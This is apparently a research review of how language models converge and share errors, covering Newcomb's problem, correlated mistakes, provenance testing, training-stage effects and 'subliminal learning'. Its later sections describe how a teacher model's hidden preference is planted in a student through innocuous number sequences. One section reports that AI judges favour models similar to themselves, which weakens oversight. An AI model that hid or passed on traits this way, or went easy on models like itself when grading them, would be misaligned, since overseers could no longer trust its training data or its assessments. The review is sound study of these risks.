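Decision theory offers a case outside politics in which some questions have correct answers and others don't, so researchers can measure capability separately from attitude. The best-known question without an agreed answer is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put \$1,000 in a transparent box, and has put \$1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take the closed box alone. You can take the closed box or both. If the predictor is right with probability $q$, the expected payoffs are

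$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,q \qquad \text{both: } 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-q)$$

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever $q$ is above 0.5005. *Evidential decision theory* therefore recommends taking one box, because the choice is evidence of what the predictor did. *Causal decision theory* recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes and the second box always adds \$1,000.

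*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post from 2026, cites a 2024 finding by Oesterheld and colleagues that more capable models were more likely to take one box. The correlation held whether they measured capability with decision-theory questions, the MMLU exam or rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' responses. This resembles the political shift with size, but here the researchers could check that the models taking one box also understood decision theory better.

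The leading models no longer differ on Newcomb's problem. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an informal test from June 2025, found that every model tested chose one box, including Grok-3, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3. Mistral Small 3.1 first replied that it had no preferences, but chose one box when told it had to decide. The 2026 post repeated the test with newer models and got the same result.

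"Smoking" in that title refers to the smoking lesion problem, a second puzzle that lets us check whether the models follow one theory. In this puzzle, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a hidden condition causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. Causal decision theory recommends smoking if you enjoy it. The simplest version of evidential decision theory recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence that you have the condition. A model that takes one box and also smokes therefore agrees with evidential theory on the first puzzle and causal theory on the second. More elaborate theories recommend this combination, so it isn't necessarily incoherent. But the puzzles are famous, and the models may be repeating the most popular answers in their training text.

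The obvious remedy is to use new questions. DTBench, from Redwood Research, has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them original and written by Oesterheld. There are 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes models' DTBench results, but its chart covers only the questions with correct answers, so it shows how well models reason about decision theory, not which theory they favour.

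Other recent work suggests that models that agree on Newcomb's problem can still play games differently. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a copy of themselves, which evidential reasoning would predict. But some model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. Training can also change a model's attitude to decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that rewarding the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 for its results in games against a copy of itself moved it towards causal decision theory. Any trend in this attitude as models become more capable could therefore reverse if developers began to train them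 on such games.

Rewording a decision problem can change models' answers even when the logic stays the same. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) had 82 models from 11 families vote, without communicating, in a scenario that set a voter's own interest against the group's. Each model answered 20 times under each of two logically equivalent descriptions. The models chose Option B in 4.3% of answers when the description stressed the risk to the individual, and in 68.8% when it stressed cooperation. The size of the effect varied by model family.

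## Do related models make the same mistakes?

Models that share a maker or a base model may share mistakes as well as opinions. Shared mistakes are better evidence that two models are related than shared correct answers, because good models give the same correct answers whether or not they are related. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right on 81% of questions. When both are wrong on a four-option question, they will pick the same wrong answer a third of the time if they choose at random among the three. If they match much more often than that, the cause could be a common ancestor, similar training text or the question itself.

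### How often do models share a wrong answer?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models gave the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% of the time on HELM. If they had picked randomly among the wrong options, they would have agreed 12.7% and 33% of the time.

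Because some wrong options are more tempting than others, models can agree more often than random choice would predict even if their errors are independent. Suppose one of the three wrong answers to every HELM question accounts for 75% of the mistakes, and the other two account for 12.5% each. When two models with independent errors are both wrong, they will choose the same answer with probability 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125², or 59%, close to the observed 60%. High average agreement therefore doesn't show that models are related. To test that, we need to compare pairs that share a maker or an ancestor with pairs that don't.

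A preference for certain answer letters can also produce shared mistakes. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, as they might if the questions needed the same missing knowledge. Apart from differences in overall ability, the largest such pattern across 24 models followed the answer letters when Ali rotated the options. This pattern depended on one model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller pattern remained without it.

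The way a leaderboard collects answers probably matters as well. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, the exam behind the Hugging Face figures, using results collected by the exam's developers. Every pair of models shared wrong answers more often than chance. When both models in a typical pair missed a ten-option question, they chose the same wrong answer roughly 17% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. That difference amounts to 13 standard deviations because the typical pair had about 4,600 such questions. A likely reason the rate is 17% here but 42% in the Hugging Face figures is that the developers have models reason in writing before answering, while Hugging Face takes whichever option the model ranks highest.

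### Company, ancestry and accuracy

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to two models' agreement when both are wrong. In this table, "accurate" means one standard deviation above average accuracy.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Two average models with no shared features | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Added by a shared company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
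| Added by a shared base architecture | 7.6 points | – |
| Added if both models are accurate | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

Related models make more similar mistakes, but most of the agreement also occurs between unrelated models. On Hugging Face, sharing both a company and an architecture raises the expected agreement from about 40% to 54%. On HELM, two accurate models from different companies agree more (74%) than two average models from the same company (62%). The regression treats each pair of models as an observation. The 60,726 pairs on Hugging Face come from only 349 models, so the small standard errors probably understate the uncertainty in the estimates.

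Once the regression accounts for accuracy, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's size raises agreement by only about a tenth of a point. A difference in size between the two models has a larger effect, lowering agreement by about two points per standard deviation.

A 90-billion-parameter Llama model that can process images gave the same answer as an earlier text-only Llama on 97% of the questions both got wrong, which makes sense if Meta built the newer model on the older one. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, matched on 99.87% of theirs, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. Either the models have an undisclosed relationship or the leaderboard's records contain an error.

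### Removing the agreement that accuracy produces

Kim and colleagues discarded every question that either model got right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept all the questions and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure also uses the probabilities that a model gives to each option. If one model gives the first of two options 49% and another gives it 51%, they choose different answers even though their probabilities are nearly identical.

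The observed agreement is the probability that one draw from each model gives the same option, averaged over the set of questions $D$:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Here $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the two models' probabilities for option $o$ of question $x$. Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. If every question has $n$ options and the models spread their mistakes evenly and independently, the expected agreement is

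$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

The final score is the excess over this, as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models agree on 75% of four-option questions and always put all their probability on one option. If each is right 80% of the time, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653, and $\kappa$ is 0.28. If each is right only 50% of the time, the expected agreement is 0.333 and $\kappa$ is 0.625. The same raw agreement is much stronger evidence of similarity between the weaker models because their expected agreement is lower.

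The score can be zero even for two identical models. If a model puts 70% on the right option of every four-option question and 10% on each of the others, then $c_{\text{obs}}$ and $c_{\text{exp}}$ for two copies of it are both 0.52, so $\kappa$ is zero. Models that spread their probability like this get low similarity scores, so $\kappa$ could rise with capability only because better models spread it less. Goel and colleagues also calculated a version that uses only each model's top answer, and it showed the same upward trend, so the spread can't be the whole explanation.

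They measured that trend by sorting 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on MMLU-Pro and on a second set of difficult tasks. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result, although the two studies drew partly on the same leaderboard. It resembles the convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found in models' utilities.

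A model that grades another model's answers will mark a wrong answer as right if it would make the same mistake. In Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%). All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after an adjustment for accuracy. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee independent grading.

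### Why would better models make more similar mistakes?

Question difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted the questions by how many models answered them correctly, and found about the same similarity at every level, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. Post-training may contribute, since similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data.

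Better models may also agree more often when they are wrong because they rule out more of the wrong options. Suppose two strong models can each eliminate the same seven of the nine wrong answers to a question, and then each pick one of the remaining two at random. They will match half the time, while two weak models that guess among all nine will match 11% of the time. Both $\kappa$ and the comparison with random choice would rate the strong models' errors as more similar, although the extra agreement comes from shared knowledge of which options are wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to correct.

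Faulty questions can also make stronger models look more alike. Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Suppose 5 of 100 answer keys are wrong, and two pairs of models each agree on all five of those questions but match on only a third of their other shared errors. A stronger pair with 10 shared errors in total will match on 67% of them, while a weaker pair with 40 will match on 42%. The rates differ only because the bad keys account for half of the stronger pair's shared errors and an eighth of the weaker pair's.

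A better baseline would use the wrong answers that other models give to each question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* does this for 38 models. For each pair, it uses the other 36 models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is, then tests whether the pair matches more often than those estimates predict. This accounts for tempting options and most incorrect answer keys, but it also discounts any mistakes that all the models share because of similar training text.

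### Mistakes without answer options

Models also share errors on questions without answer options. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unknown quantities. Two models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 when the analysis limited the influence of extreme questions. Pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other pairs. An audit of the answer key flagged 5.5% of the questions, but removing them changed the models' mean error by only 5.3%, so mistakes in the key were not the main cause of the shared errors.

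In contrast, separate answers from the same model had nearly independent errors once the analysis removed the average error on the question. The shared error therefore comes from how models respond to a question, and averaging more runs won't remove it. Adding more models may not remove it either. In one test, averaging over all 15 models didn't reduce the bias at all, while independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of 3.87.

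*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and contrasts it with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. This comparison is weaker than it looks. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, both forecasters' errors contain the same outcome. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters always say 50% plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 points. The outcomes have a standard deviation of 50 points, so the errors correlate at

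$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.86$$

even though the two forecasts are unrelated. Human forecasters' errors contain the outcome too, but the human figure comes from other research, which may have used very different questions.

Kim and colleagues' third dataset has a similar weakness. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and each model's error was its rating minus a human one. Any quirk of the human ratings therefore appears in every model's errors and can make those errors correlate. The errors correlated substantially, but coming from the same company had no statistically significant effect on the correlation.

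Applicants may care more about whether the models' ratings agree than whether the ratings are wrong. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that used different models to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get none. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been poor fits for the job, so the simulation doesn't show how many the models excluded unfairly.

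### Network design or training data?

The 7.6 points that a shared architecture adds on Hugging Face mix the effects of design and ancestry. Kim and colleagues identified architecture by the name of the software class that runs the model, such as "Qwen2ForCausalLM". Most models with that label are fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, so they share an ancestor and much of their training data as well as a design. The "LlamaForCausalLM" label is broader, covering Meta's models and some that DeepSeek and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained themselves.

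Goel and colleagues made a small but more direct comparison. Nearly all language models are transformers, which relate each word to all the earlier ones. Mamba, a different design, carries forward a running summary of the text. The Technology Innovation Institute has released 7-billion-parameter Falcon3 models of both kinds. The researchers compared these with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two transformers of similar accuracy. The table gives $\kappa$ for each pair.

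| Pair | Shared maker | Shared design | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | Yes | No | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | No | Yes | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | No | Yes | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | No | No | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | No | No | 0.011 | 0.058 |

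Goel and colleagues conclude that design may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. Among base models, the two Falcon models are more alike than any pair from different makers, which supports this conclusion. But among instruction-tuned models, the Falcon transformer is closer to Llama and Mistral than to Falcon Mamba. In both groups, the Falcon transformer is also more than twice as similar to the other makers' transformers as Falcon Mamba is, so design may have a real effect.

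With only one Mamba model, these results don't separate the effect of network design from that of training data. The two Falcon models may have learned from different text, and the three transformers may have had more similar post-training. A cleaner experiment would train both designs from scratch on identical data and then compare their mistakes. Suzuki and colleagues did this with models that differed only in random seed or size.

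### Working back from answers to ancestry

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, used models' outputs to build a family tree. They adapted a method that geneticists use to compare populations, with short fragments of text in place of genes and a model's continuations in place of gene variants. Each model continued 128 fragments of mathematics or computer code 32 times, and the researchers kept the first four characters of each continuation. If $P_1(a \mid g)$ is the share of the first model's continuations of fragment $g$ that begin with $a$, the similarity of two models is

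$$S = \frac{\sum_{g,a} P_1(a \mid g)\,P_2(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g,a} P_1(a \mid g)^2 \;\sum_{g,a} P_2(a \mid g)^2}}$$

and the distance between them is $-\log S$. Suppose there is only one fragment, which the first model continues with "then" 75% of the time and "when" 25% of the time, while the second model uses each half the time. The similarity is 0.89 and the distance is 0.11. Identical models have a distance of zero. A standard algorithm then turns the distances between all pairs into a tree.

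This method placed most of the 111 open models and 45 closed ones in their known families. For five models in the Mistral family with published ancestries, the tree built from the mathematics fragments matched the true tree exactly, while the one built from the code fragments had the right branches but the wrong root.

The method can't always distinguish shared ancestry from shared training text. The OPT, Pythia and Falcon families come from different makers, but the tree mixed them together, probably because several of these models were trained on versions of the same web archive, Common Crawl. Results for commercial chat models are also less reliable, because their services add text around each prompt, so the models no longer continue exactly the same fragments.

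Newer methods test whether one particular model descends from another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) does this by sending random prompts to a model and its suspected parent, then checking whether their outputs match more often than those of unrelated models. This comparison accounts for matches that any two models would produce, but two models with similar training text may still match unusually often even if neither descends from the other.

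*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) addresses that problem with a test based on the order of the training examples, which developers shuffle at random. Later examples leave stronger traces in the finished model, so a descendant's behaviour should correlate with the original model's training order. A model that learned from the same text in a different random order should show no such correlation. The test works only if the tester knows the original order.

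*Stemma* (2026) presents a test that needs the original model's scores for possible next words, but only ordinary text from the suspected descendant. The test counts two models as related only if they are the same model or one derives from the other, no matter how similar their training or performance is. It also assumes that nobody has altered the suspected descendant to evade the test. If any of these tests found evidence of descent, that evidence would still not show which answer tendencies the descendant had kept.

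### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Models can also give similar answers to questions with no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts from real users to more than 70 models, and report detailed results for 25 of them. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, and the researchers compared the answers' embeddings. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models used the same phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

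These scores need a baseline, because any two answers to a question about phone cases will have something in common. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to different prompts have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but only as a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter baseline, the similarity between answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, a threshold that Jiang and colleagues used as a sign of convergence. Same-prompt pairs in the Jiang study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for the baseline.

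Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. In the original paper, the answers fell into two main groups, which described time as a river or a weaver. In the new data, 80.5% of answers used a river, 13.6% used a weaver, and the rest used a variety of less common images. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

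Neither study collected answers from people, who might also choose the river. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who compared models with people on creative tasks and found the models' responses much more alike than people's. So the models probably do converge, but the similarity scores alone exaggerate how much.

### How can models converge and still be recognisable?

This convergence is compatible with the finding that a classifier can identify a text's source 97% of the time, because two sets of answers can be very similar on average and still differ reliably in a few places. Suppose two models give the same answer to 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions and always give opposite answers to the other five. Anyone who knows how each model answers the other five can identify either model by asking it just one of those questions.

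This is why subtracting what the models' responses had in common helped Modarres and colleagues' classifier. For example, the river metaphor for time was common across models, so it does little to identify which one wrote an answer. But 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors to choose from, and these came mainly from five of the 15 models.

Some of the remaining differences are related to which mistakes models make. The study of 38 models described above also measured how differently pairs of models construct their answers to open-ended prompts. It used file compression, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two answers take up less space when compressed together if they are constructed similarly. The measure excludes differences that come only from the answers' length and the characters in them.

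Pairs of models with less similar construction were less likely to share wrong answers on each of ten unrelated benchmarks, even after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was modest (−0.22), leaving most of the variation between pairs unexplained. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes once construction was held constant. Majority votes from panels of five models chosen for varied construction gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than those from other panels of similar accuracy.

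## Which stage of training gives a model its answer tendencies?

To find out which stage of training gives a model its answer tendencies, researchers have to change one stage at a time. They can give one base model different post-training, or give different base models the same post-training. Comparing finished assistants from different makers doesn't separate the causes, because the assistants usually differ in size, pretraining text and post-training at once. Models from the same maker tend to share mistakes, but that doesn't show which stage is responsible either.

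Suppose researchers apply two post-training recipes, X and Y, to two base models of the same size, A and B, and score how cautious the four resulting assistants are:

| | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 5 | 3 |
| Base model B | 3 | 1 |

Suppose base model A trained with recipe X scores 5, and that switching to base model B lowers the score by 2 points, as does switching to recipe Y. Outsiders can usually test only the assistants that companies release. If these are A with Y and B with X, both score 3, and neither stage seems to matter. If they are A with X and B with Y, their scores differ by 4 points, and either stage could be the cause.

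In general, the score of base model $p$ with recipe $q$ is

$$\mu + B_p + R_q + I_{pq}$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $B_p$ and $R_q$ are the effects of the base model and the recipe, and $I_{pq}$ is any extra effect of that recipe on that base model. In the table $I_{pq}$ is zero, because changing the recipe costs 2 points with either base model. Real recipes may affect some base models more than others, so researchers need all four combinations. They also need to repeat each training run, because the same data with a different random seed produces a slightly different model.

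### Swapping instructions between two base models

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran this experiment on cognitive biases. They fine-tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions with answers, using three random seeds per combination. They then measured 32 biases, such as the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate.

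A model's base affected its answer tendencies more than its instructions did. Across the 32 scores, models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than models with different bases. Models with the same instructions were only about 4% closer. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned. The 11% difference is modest, though, and OLMo and T5 also differ in design, size and pretraining text, so the experiment doesn't show which of these matters.

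A base model's influence may only become visible after fine-tuning. One test measured how much a conclusion's believability sways a model's judgement of an argument. OLMo and T5 scored nearly the same before fine-tuning (0.04 and −0.03), but after their standard fine-tuning OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Most of their fine-tuned versions kept these opposite directions even when the researchers swapped the instructions.

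*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar delay. The researchers added descriptions of a desired character to one model's pretraining text from the start. At the end of pretraining, this model scored 52.1% on a test of its values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. After the same post-training, they scored 66.7% and 55.2%. The base models' scores came from the probabilities they assigned to the answer options, which may have hidden some of the earlier difference. Even so, comparing two base models can understate how much the assistants trained from them will differ.

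### Following opinions through post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) kept the base model fixed and tracked its opinions during post-training. They did this for four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and fine-tuned each on two popular datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model.

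At regular checkpoints, each model wrote five answers to each of 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Its classifications matched the researchers' own in 92% of a sample of 100. If $v_t(s)$ is the average probability of stance $s$ on a topic at checkpoint $t$, the *drift* between two checkpoints is

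$$v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s)$$

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised it by only 1 point but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. These changes reflect the datasets' content. Among examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

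In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals to answer and 38% gave a balanced view. A model fine-tuned on WildChat may therefore look moderate because it has learned from GPT-3.5's responses to decline questions, even though its developer chose the dataset only to teach it to follow instructions.

### Why preference training often changes less

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two common preference datasets, using three methods. PPO trains a model to write answers that a separate *reward model* scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using the fine-tuned model as a reference. SimPO also uses pairs, but has no reference model. The table shows how the probability of a supportive answer changed after training on one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

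| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +5 points | +11 points | +20 points |
| DPO | +7 points | +2 points | +1 point |
| SimPO | +11 points | +18 points | +27 points |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of preference training as minimal to none, which understates some of these results. SimPO changed answers on immigration by 18 points, more than the 15-point change from fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on Alpaca. But PPO and SimPO mostly moved answers from neutral to supportive, so they didn't reverse the models' positions.

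Their explanation for the limited change is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take similar positions and differ mainly in style. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. DPO increases the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred answer $w$ and the rejected answer $l$. Suppose an answer's log-probability is the sum of a part $s$ for its stance and a part $t$ for its style. The difference is then

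$$(s_w - s_l) + (t_w - t_l)$$

If both answers take the same stance, the first bracket is zero no matter how strongly the model favours that stance. Training can then improve the result only by changing the model's style preferences.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a Qwen model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two versions of the dataset, one that always preferred the supportive answer and one that always rejected it. Training on the first version with DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points, while SimPO raised it by 15 and PPO left it unchanged. Training on the second version with DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Preference training can therefore change a model's positions when the answers differ clearly, but it doesn't always override earlier training.

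The differences between the methods are harder to interpret. DPO used a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so each of its updates could be much larger. Different methods normally need different rates, but the higher rate may account for some of DPO's stronger effect. PPO also changed the model more when the researchers weakened its penalty.

Tests of commercial models provide some evidence that supervised fine-tuning is important. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on tests of refusals, harmful answers, cheating on programming tasks and ethical dilemmas. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

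### Do opinions depend on the base model too?

A model's opinions seem to depend more on post-training data than its cognitive biases do. One likely reason is that fine-tuning examples often contain positions on subjects like immigration but rarely show how to respond to framing. The base model may have more influence on tendencies that the fine-tuning data barely cover.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) provides some evidence that answer tendencies come from post-training. The study applied the same five kinds of post-training to three base models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. On questions about political parties that the training covered, the average strength of the models' preferences was almost identical, at 35.4 to 35.6 on the study's scale. For Llama, the average was only 18.8 on questions that the training didn't cover. These averages ignore the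 direction of a preference, so they don't show that the three models preferred the same things.

Different post-training can also change which questions distinguish a model from related models. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examined when models give up their answers under pressure from a user, and found that models with the same base did so on different items. A model's own checkpoint after DPO predicted most of its final pattern, a model with the same base but different post-training predicted far less, and the base model predicted the least. A late checkpoint should predict the final model well, but the weak predictions from related models suggest that post-training creates many of the model-by-item effects on this kind of test.

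Pretraining text can still have a lasting influence on a model's answers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding descriptions of well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

A base model can also influence an assistant indirectly, through the reward model that scores the assistant's answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favoured words about agency, such as personal achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, such as connection with others. The Llama and Gemma base models differed in the same way. A developer who uses a Gemma reward model to train a Llama assistant may therefore pass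 on some of Gemma's preferences.

### A preference hidden in numbers

A model can learn another model's opinions from a dataset that contains them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that models can also pass on preferences through text that seems unrelated to them, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the experimental design and repeats it.

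A *teacher* model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues sequences of random numbers. A filter keeps only correctly formatted numbers. The researchers fine-tune a *student*, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these sequences. They train a control student on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. Then they ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

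The effect can be very large. In one test with Qwen2.5 7B, the teacher's instruction expressed a love of Donald Trump. The control student named Trump in 0.06% of answers to a question about its favourite politician, and the student trained on the teacher's numbers named him in about 78%. But the effect varied widely across preferences and models. Qwen students became less likely to name an elephant, dog or tiger after training on numbers from teachers whose instructions expressed a love of those animals. Gemma 3 4B showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral 8B showed almost none.

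The student may also acquire a related preference instead of the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that in 678 of 900 tests, some other trait increased more than the teacher's. More data makes the transfer more precise. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested preferences for 16 animals and compared each student with a control. With 1,000 examples, the teacher's animal gained the most in only two cases, and a teacher that loved tigers could produce a student that preferred lions. With 40,000 examples, the teacher's animal gained the most in 14 cases.

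### Why a shared base model helps

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect this effect between copies of one model. In a simplified version, the teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and the teacher's preference comes from a small change $\Delta$ to them. On any set of prompts, this changes the teacher's outputs by approximately $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. If the student trains to match those outputs by minimising the squared error, its first step is $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

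$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher whenever $\Delta$ has any effect on the outputs, even if the prompts ask only for numbers. If the student has a different base model, it starts from different parameters and the argument no longer applies. Real training takes many steps on sampled text, so the argument explains why transfer is possible but doesn't predict its size.

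Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction given to the teacher shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, and that training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. Undoing the student's shift along that direction removed more than half of the preference it had acquired. Directions taken from Qwen or OLMo were most useful for predicting text from the same model, which could explain why preferences don't pass easily between the two.

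Later experiments show that a shared base model helps but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that differed from them in various ways. They counted how many students were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
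|---|---|---|
| Copies of one Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting values, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting values, same order of training text | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting values and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains overstate typical transfer, because they exclude every student that failed to beat all the controls. The models were also small, and many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability. The practical risk from text alone therefore seems much greater between closely related models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same pattern with letter counting. A Qwen student's accuracy rose from about 27% to 59.8% after training on ordinary answers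 from a Qwen teacher that was good at the task. A Nemotron student trained on Qwen's answers scored 9.5%, no better than before.

Preferences pass between different models more easily when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, a method developers also use. When Tang and colleagues tested this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is less surprising than transfer through numbers, because the student could learn the teacher's probabilities for words like "bear" even though the training text never mentioned animals. Removing animal names from those probabilities sharply reduced the transfer.

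### How stable is an acquired preference?

A preference acquired this way may be strong under one prompt but have poor stability across formats. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The system prompt during training identified the student as ChatGPT. The student named a wolf in 97.9% of its answers with that same system prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's standard one.

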